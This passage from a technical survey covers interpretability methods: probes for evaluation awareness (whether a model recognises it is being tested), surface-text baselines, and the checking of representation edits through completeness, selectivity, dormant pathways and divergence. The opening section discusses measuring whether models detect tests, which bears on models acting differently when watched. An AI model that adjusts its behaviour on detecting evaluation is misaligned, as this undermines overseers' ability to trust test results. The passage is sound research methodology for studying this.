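Evaluation-awareness probes try to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Researchers usually train them on benchmark questions and ordinary chat messages, which also differ in format. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated purpose from format by crossing them. One group of prompts consisted of real user requests that another language model had rewritten as benchmark questions. Another used opening lines from a dialogue benchmark, which look like casual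 chat. The table gives the percentage of each group that linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified as evaluation:

| Probe's training data | Benchmark questions | Casual lines from a benchmark | Ordinary user requests | User requests in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and ordinary requests | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| All four groups | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

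The first probe clearly responds to format. Rewriting the user requests in an academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect on it, so it does not simply respond to formal language.

The second row is less convincing as evidence for Devbunova's claim that a probe can learn the real concept once format and purpose are no longer correlated. The held-out prompts in that row come from the same sources as the training prompts, and all the "deployment" prompts come from one collection of user requests, so the probe may have learned to recognise the sources. A better test would hold out a whole source of prompts. It is also unclear why the opening line of a dialogue should be a sign that a model is being tested, so the first probe's 0% on those lines may not be a mistake.

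Other researchers keep the task the same and change only the sentences around it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) built its probe from 16 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair had the same task and were similar in length and style, but one presented the task as a test and the other as a user's request. The paper argues that this matching makes the probe unlikely to pick up unrelated features.

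*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) found that the direction separating test prompts from ordinary-use prompts depended heavily on the words that signalled a test, even when the tasks were perfectly matched. Noël wrote six ways to present a task as a test and six ways to present it as ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs of framings around identical task text. The direction for each pair was the difference between the average representations of the two kinds of prompt. Directions from the same pair but different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs had a similarity of only 0.37.

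The choice of framing could also reverse a study's conclusion. Across four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, the correlation between model size and evaluation awareness was +0.94 with one pair of framings and −0.82 with another. Noël then estimated how reliably a score could distinguish the models (1 is perfect). Reliability would reach only 0.021 with unlimited test items and one pair of framings, but 0.541 with unlimited framings. It may be low partly because the four models hardly differ, since their scores averaged over all framings lay within 0.023 of each other. Whatever the reason, a study with one framing cannot rank them.

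### What the words alone can predict

A surface-text baseline is a classifier that uses only features of the input text, such as word counts, length and punctuation. The researcher trains and tests it on the same examples as the probe and reports both scores. If the baseline does as well as the probe, the probe's score is not evidence that the network encodes anything beyond the wording.

Noël applied a similar check to the data that researchers use to score evaluation-awareness probes. In that dataset, the "test" items are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the "deployment" items are real user requests, so surface form alone largely separates the two. Noël constructed a direction to carry no information about evaluation, and it still reproduced a substantial part of each published score.

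In the first experiment of *Before the Choice*, a baseline using seven features of the text and the model's choice of move had a pair accuracy of 0.195, almost ten times the probe's 0.020. Sion also changed the design of the mazes after checking for surface clues. The original target, the last state on the rejected path, always had the smallest reward printed in the prompt. In the later mazes, the number of times each label appeared initially revealed which branch continued, so Sion lengthened the dead ends to make the counts equal.

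*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) compares lie-detection probes with and without a hidden representation. All of the probes receive the query and the model's reply, and those at higher levels of access also receive the representation. The improvement from adding the representation is more relevant to a claim about the network than the final score is.

*Excess Separability* shows why subtracting a baseline requires care. It compared test items that a model might have seen in training with similar items that it should not have seen. Probe accuracy varied with depth even when the model had seen neither set, so a single baseline score for the whole network would be misleading. The variation was larger when the two sets differed more in their wording (a correlation of 0.87 over six comparisons). The estimated correction was also noisy. Including the uncertainty in the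 baseline raised the p-value of the only apparently significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

How powerful the baseline should be depends on the claim. A classifier that can read Spanish endings will identify the gender of "programadora" perfectly, but that is not evidence against the claim that BERT encodes gender. Pimentel and colleagues' argument implies that a sufficiently powerful text classifier could match any probe. The baseline is most useful when it uses only the shortcuts the researcher wants to exclude, such as length, format or individual words.

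Minimal pairs can remove some of these shortcuts by design. Swapping the two branches in Sion's mazes doesn't change how often each label occurs, so a classifier that only counts labels must give both mazes the same answer. If that classifier gets both mazes in any pair right, the edit did more than swap the branches.

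## Checking that the counterfactual changed only what it should

An edited representation is a list of several hundred numbers, so nobody can see what changed just by looking at it, as they could with an edited sentence. An edit meant to change the subject's grammatical number might leave a second copy of that information in place, or change the verb's tense as well. A researcher who passes the representation to the later layers without checking it may misread the result, because the output might stay the same only because the edit missed the property, or change only because the edit altered something else.

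### Completeness and selectivity

Canby and colleagues measure both failures with validation probes, which they train separately from the probe that guides the edit and use only for checking. One validation probe predicts the property that the edit targets, and others predict properties that the edit should not change. Each probe assigns a probability to every possible value of its property, and the researcher compares these probabilities with those a perfect edit would produce.

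The comparison uses total variation distance, δ, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. After a perfect alteration, the new value would have a probability of 1, so

completeness = 1 − δ(P_after, P_target),

which is simply the probability that the validation probe gives to the new value. After a perfect removal, all k values would be equally probable. No set of probabilities can be further than 1 − 1/k from that target, so the formula rescales the distance:

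completeness = 1 − [k/(k − 1)] δ(P_after, P_uniform).

Intervention selectivity, which has nothing to do with control tasks, compares the probabilities of an untargeted property before and after the edit:

selectivity = 1 − δ(P_after, P_before)/m.

Here m is the furthest the probabilities could have moved, which is 1 minus the smallest original probability. Canby and colleagues average both scores over the test examples and define reliability as their harmonic mean, 2CS/(C + S), which is low whenever either score is low. An edit that does nothing is perfectly selective, but its reliability is close to zero because it is hardly complete.

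Suppose an edit is meant to make a singular subject plural, and the validation probe then gives "plural" a probability of 0.9. The distance between (0.1, 0.9) and the target (0, 1) is 0.1, so completeness is 0.9. The probabilities for a nearby noun's number also move from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.6, 0.4), a distance of 0.2. They could have moved as far as (0, 1), a distance of 0.8, so selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. Reliability is 2 × 0.9 × 0.75 / 1.65, or about 0.82.

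Selectivity covers only the properties the researcher measured. An edit with a score of 1 may still have changed the verb's tense if no validation probe tested for tense.

### Six methods on BERT

Canby and colleagues compared six editing methods on BERT. The model had to choose between the singular and plural forms of a missing verb in sentences from Wikipedia, and it chose correctly 98.62% of the time before any edit. The edits targeted the subject's grammatical number. The untargeted property was the grammatical number of the noun just before the blank when that noun was not the subject, like "keys" in "the boy with the keys ___ the door".

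Canby and colleagues used 40% of the sentences to train the validation probes, 40% to train the probes behind the edits, and the remaining 20%, about 305,000 sentences, for testing. Only a sixth of the test sentences contain a noun of the second kind, so selectivity was measured on about 50,000. They removed the correlation between the two nouns' grammatical number from the validation probes' training data but left it in the data for the edits, because researchers often can't remove it there.

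INLP and RLACE remove the property, and AlterRep alters it along linear probes' directions. The other three methods follow the gradient of an MLP probe but may not change any entry of the representation by more than a fixed amount. FGSM takes one step, PGD takes many small ones, and AutoAttack combines several search procedures. These are the final-layer scores, with each method at its most reliable strength:

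| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear alteration | 1.000 | 0.716 | 0.835 |
| FGSM | Gradient alteration | 0.892 | 0.399 | 0.552 |
| AutoAttack | Gradient alteration | 0.843 | 0.369 | 0.514 |
| PGD | Gradient alteration | 0.734 | 0.390 | 0.509 |
| INLP | Linear removal | 0.331 | 0.779 | 0.464 |
| RLACE | Linear removal | 0.296 | 0.778 | 0.429 |

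The ranking depends on the layer. The gradient methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. FGSM and PGD at layer 4 gave the best compromise between completeness and selectivity across all layers. Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT encodes number less linearly in its earlier layers, which would explain why linear edits do worse there. The printed formula for AlterRep multiplies by the whole representation, whereas the original method multiplies by the probe's direction, so anyone reproducing the AlterRep results should check the code.

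More reliable edits also tended to change BERT's choice of verb more often, though Canby and colleagues tested this only in the final layer. With AlterRep, accuracy fell almost to zero at most strengths, so the edit reversed BERT's choices rather than making them random. But the correlation between reliability and changed verbs comes mostly from completeness. The gradient methods reversed the most verbs at strengths above their most reliable setting, where completeness was nearly perfect and selectivity had fallen further. A large effect on the output therefore doesn't show that an edit was selective.

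### Whether the scores are fair to removal

AlterRep and INLP used the same linear probes, but AlterRep's completeness was 1.000 and INLP's was 0.331. Canby and colleagues think the problem is that INLP removes a property instead of changing its value. Changing "boy" to "boys" gives a real sentence, but the subject of an English sentence is always singular or plural. A representation without grammatical number therefore corresponds to no input, and a validation probe was not trained on anything like it.

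The scoring also contributes. Canby and colleagues set equal probabilities as the target because a network with no information about the subject's number should not favour either value. They accept that a probe retrained on stripped representations would learn to predict the label frequencies, but a frozen network is not retrained. However, 69.8% of the subjects in the test data are singular, and the validation probes were trained on data that kept the natural label frequencies. A validation probe might well predict those frequencies when the representation contains no number information. A flawless removal would then have a completeness of only 1 − 2 × (0.698 − 0.5), or about 0.60.

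Removal also requires more precision than alteration. An alteration can push a representation far past the probe's boundary and still score close to 1, whereas a removal has to place every representation on the boundary itself.

Neither point accounts for the whole gap. A completeness of 0.331 means the validation probe still gave one of the two values a probability of about 83% on average, well above 70%. Some of the remaining information is probably information that INLP was not designed to remove, since it hides a property only from linear probes and these validation probes were MLPs. With linear validation probes, both removal methods scored higher on completeness and lower on selectivity, but the ranking of methods at each layer stayed the same. Refitting a probe after a removal is a better test of what remains, because completeness measures what a probe trained on the original representations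 still predicts from the altered ones.

### Probes that lean on the wrong feature

An edit changes whatever features its probe relies on. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe may rely on features correlated with the property even when the property's own features already give perfect accuracy.

For example, let p be a feature that encodes the subject's number and m a feature that a later classifier depends on for another task. The training data has two plural subjects, at (p, m) = (1, 1) and (3, −1), and two singular ones, at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The sign of p always gives the right answer, while the sign of m is right only half the time. A maximum-margin probe, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest points, still gives m as much weight as p. If it used p alone, the nearest points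 would be 1 unit from the boundary, but with p + m all four points are about 1.41 units away.

Deleting this probe's direction turns (p, m) into ((p − m)/2, (m − p)/2), so an input at (3, 1) moves to (1, −1). A later classifier that uses only m then reverses its answer, although it never used the subject's number. Its new input, (m − p)/2, depends on p, so the classifier is now sensitive to the property that the deletion was meant to hide.

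Kumar and colleagues show that this happens whenever the other features can separate the points nearest the ideal probe's boundary by label. Their proof uses maximum-margin classifiers, which logistic regression approaches if trained long enough on separable data. The condition is easy to meet, because in a space with hundreds of dimensions some direction will almost always separate a handful of points by chance. But the proof does not establish how much weight the wrong features get, and a weight that arises by chance could be tiny.

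Kumar and colleagues measured the damage by training task classifiers on data in which the unwanted property had only one value, so the classifiers had no reason to use it. They then applied INLP, which should not have changed the classifiers' accuracy. One classifier judged whether one sentence contradicted another, and the unwanted property was the presence of a word such as "no" or "never". Its accuracy fell to chance whenever the property and the task labels were correlated. In two tasks on Twitter posts, accuracy fell below 60%. In a synthetic task, it fell to chance even without a correlation, though a stronger correlation made it fall sooner.

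Under amnesic probing, each of these drops would count as evidence that the classifier had used the property. Deleting random directions as a control would not expose the mistake, because random directions contain less task-relevant information. Stopping INLP early did not help either. In the synthetic task, where the unwanted property was sentence length, one classifier's accuracy started to fall after several rounds of removal. By then, changing the length shifted its predictions by about 25 percentage points, more than before the removal.

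Kumar and colleagues recommend running any removal method on a clean classifier first. They also propose a spuriousness score, |1 − A/A*|. A is the classifier's accuracy on examples that break the usual correlation, and A* is a clean classifier's accuracy on the same examples. If A is 60% and A* is 80%, the score is 0.25.

Canby and colleagues reply that such criticisms concern models that someone could retrain to use the property, and that critics had tested only linear removal. The first point does not fit Kumar and colleagues' main INLP experiments, which kept the task classifier frozen. The second is correct, and alteration was more reliable overall. But Kumar and colleagues objected to damage to other properties, which selectivity measures, and the two removal methods had the highest selectivity. The gradient methods scored 0.37 to 0.40 and disturbed the neighbouring noun far more, so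 the criticism also applies to alteration.

### Dormant pathways

An edit can change the output in exactly the predicted way through a route that the network does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrated this with a network that copies its input. Given x, it computes the representation h = (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃. The third coordinate carries x to the output. The first has no effect on the output, and the second is dormant, meaning that it would affect the output if it changed but is always zero.

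Their edit, called subspace patching, takes a direction v of length 1 and copies the value along it from another input's representation, h′:

h_patched = h + (v·h′ − v·h) v.

If x = 1 and the other input is 5, patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the representation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the output for the other input, so the edit succeeded, but it didn't change the third coordinate, which normally carries the signal. Instead, the patch took the difference between the inputs from the first coordinate, which is disconnected from the output, and added it to the normally dormant second coordinate, which affects the output. A probe on the first coordinate would also predict x perfectly, so a probe can be accurate and an edit can succeed on a path that the network never uses.

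Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, which had to finish sentences in which two people, say Mary and John, go somewhere and John then gives something to someone. The model normally prefers "Mary". They searched by gradient descent for a direction that encodes which name comes first, a technique called distributed alignment search. One search covered the hidden activations of an MLP layer that earlier work had found to matter little for this task, and another the residual stream, the running total to which all layers add. The table gives the percentage by which each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, with anything over 100% reversing it on average:

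| What they patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations at that point | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP layer, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that the layer's output weights map to zero. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random ones.

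Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the test for a disconnected part also rejects directions the network actually uses. In the copying network, that direction is (0, 0, 1). Removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along that gives 1.8 instead of the correct 5.

This result depends on not rescaling the shortened vector. Makelov and colleagues do rescale it to length 1, because they patch the whole line that it spans. With rescaling, the patched representation in this network is (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so the honest direction passes the test, although Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger. The misleading direction also passes, because the output weights respond to only one line and both directions reduce to that line. With either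 convention, the test does not distinguish the two directions in the toy network.

Wu and colleagues also argue that the GPT-2 result is weak. The MLP patch made the model choose the other name only 4.2% of the time, which they read as a failure to find any structure. A large percentage change in a preference can leave every answer unchanged. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection, replying that several components often contribute to one signal, so a single component that shifts half the preference matters. A second experiment, on factual recall, is more vulnerable to criticism because it fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair.

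More fundamentally, Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" and regard such directions as real facts about how a network distributes information. They may be right about what the network could do, but a claim that it uses a property is about what it does in ordinary runs. The best evidence about those runs is in the last row of the table. When Makelov and colleagues replaced all of the MLP layer's activations with those from the other sentence, the model became slightly more confident in the original name. That layer was therefore not carrying the signal, regardless of what the chosen direction does or how one splits it into parts.

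### Activations the network never reaches

Dormant pathways are a special case of a wider problem: edits produce representations that no input would. Suppose a network's representations fill a disc of radius r centred on the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the disc. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that swapping coordinates between enough pairs of representations produces a point outside nearly every shape except a box aligned with the axes.

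They also measured how far edited representations were from real ones for three common methods: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing a representation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and distributed alignment search. They used earth mover's distance, which is roughly how far the points of one set must move to turn it into another. For all three methods, the edited representations were further from the real ones than the real ones were from each other in the baseline comparison.

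Such a departure can be harmless. If the next layer multiplies by a weight matrix W and the edit adds a vector v with Wv = 0, the product does not change. A departure can also be deliberate. The toy example uses (a, b, −ab) to test a frozen probe, not to support a claim about the network's ordinary behaviour. Grant and colleagues also stress that whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim.

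Their example of a harmful case is a small network with three hidden units, each of which outputs zero unless its input is positive. The network predicts class A if the units' sum is positive and class B otherwise:

| Input | Representation | Hidden units | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |
| Second A | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| First B | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
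| Second B | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| First B, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| Second B, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |

The edit adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and the network then classifies both B inputs as A. But the first input changes class only through the third hidden unit, which is inactive for every real input, so a researcher who looked only at the output would count both edits as successes.

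Grant and colleagues suggest moving each edited representation to the nearest point between real A representations. Here both edited vectors move to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the sum falls to zero, and the effect disappears. They take this as confirmation that the effect came from the divergence. But the correction also cancels the second edit, which worked through a unit that real A inputs use, because this network does not classify the midpoint between its two A representations as A. A point between real representations is therefore not necessarily realistic either. In this case, checking which units become active is more informative.

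An edit can also cause a change that appears only in other contexts. Grant and colleagues extended the network with a context value and a third class, C. The network still classified the edited first B input as A when the context value was below 0.75. Above that, it classified the input as C, at values where it would not classify any unedited input as C. An experiment that used only context values below 0.75 would have missed this.

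To keep edits realistic, Grant and colleagues modified distributed alignment search by adding a penalty that pulls each edited representation towards the average of real ones with the intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced divergence without making the edits less accurate. In a synthetic task, a version of the method trained on this penalty alone cut the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, with accuracy above 99% in both cases. Directions that had produced more divergence in training transferred less well to unfamiliar classes. Grant and colleagues warn that a smaller divergence lowers the risk of a hidden pathway but does not rule one out.

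### Edits that can do anything

The edits so far have mostly followed straight directions. If a network encodes a property nonlinearly, a researcher may want a more flexible edit, but a flexible enough edit makes the test meaningless.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studies tests of whether a network follows a given algorithm. The researcher trains a reversible function, called an alignment map, that rewrites each representation as separate parts, one for each variable in the algorithm. To change a variable, the researcher replaces its part with the same part from another input's representation, converts the result back and runs the remaining layers. The score is how often the output matches what the algorithm would produce after the same swap.

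Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm can get a perfect score on every network, given five conditions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as sentences are.
2. Every layer gives different inputs different representations.
3. Every layer has some representation that leads to each possible output.
4. The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
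5. The network solves the task.

The second and third conditions make the theorem plausible. Under the second, every representation identifies its input, and under the third, some vector produces any output one might want. A sufficiently contrived map can therefore look up the right answer for each input and return a vector that produces it. Pimentel, also a co-author here, and colleagues used the second condition in the same way to argue that an unlimited probe can extract anything the sentence contains. The theorem extends this concern about over-capable probes to edits.

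The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. With the most flexible maps, Sutter and colleagues scored over 80% on small networks with random weights. They also scored almost perfectly on untrained Pythia language models, on a name-completion task like the one Makelov and colleagues used. With linear maps, the score for a 410-million-parameter model rose during training roughly in step with the model's own accuracy, as one would hope. But Sutter and colleagues admit they cannot formally justify preferring linear maps.

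The flexible map failed when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in training, because its success had depended on particular names. This suggests that testing on new names is a practical way to detect such dependence.

The theorem applies most directly to edits that researchers train on the network's output, because they train the map to produce the same result that they then count as evidence. It applies less directly to a gradient edit that follows a probe trained on labels. Such an edit can be just as nonlinear, but researchers don't use the network's output to build it.

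### Validation probes are probes too

Every doubt about the original probe also applies to the validation probe. For example, flipping the third coordinate of the earlier representation (a, b, ab) gives a completeness of 1 when measured with a linear validation probe that uses that coordinate, but 0 with a multi-layer probe that computes the product from a and b. Both probes are accurate on unedited data, and the edit did exactly what the researcher intended.

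FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack were originally ways of fooling image classifiers with small changes, and an edit may similarly exploit quirks in one probe's weights without changing what the representation encodes. Training the validation probe on separate data makes it less likely to share those quirks. Making the labels unrelated discourages reliance on a known correlate but doesn't address unlabelled ones, and Kumar and colleagues proved that a probe can put weight on features that do not improve its accuracy.

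Comparing several types of validation probe exposes the remaining uncertainty. If linear and multi-layer probes agree, as they did on the ranking of methods in BERT, the conclusion does not depend on one type of probe. If they disagree, as in the toy example, the edit changed one form of the property but left the information needed to recover another. Adding more probes cannot settle the matter, because each new probe is open to the same doubt. Other kinds of evidence can, such as the network's output on predictions that played no part in building the edit, or the effect of swapping in a representation from a real input.

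### A checklist

The order matters, because a failure at an early step makes the later results uninterpretable.

1. Test the validation probes on unedited examples in which the property and its likely correlates disagree. If accuracy drops there, the validation probe is reading a correlate.
2. Measure completeness with at least two types of validation probe, and refit a probe after a removal. Low scores everywhere mean that the edit was too weak or missed a copy. A high score from one type and a low score from another suggests that the property can still be recomputed or has a second encoding.
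3. Measure selectivity for each likely correlate at several edit strengths. If it falls as completeness rises, the edit is moving the correlate along with the property.
4. Apply the edit to a classifier that does not use the property. If its accuracy falls, or its answers begin to depend on the property, the edit is damaging something else.
5. Compare the distance between edited and real representations with the distance between two samples of real ones. A much larger distance, or units that are active only after the edit, means that the network is in a state it never normally reaches.
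6. Replace all the activations at the edited point with those from a real input that has the other value. If the narrow edit changes the output and the full replacement does not, suspect a dormant pathway.
7. Repeat the edit with new words and in other contexts. An effect that disappears was fitted to the training examples, and one that changes character points to a side effect that the first context concealed.
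8. Repeat the whole procedure on a network with random weights. If it succeeds there too, the edit is flexible enough to create the result by itself.
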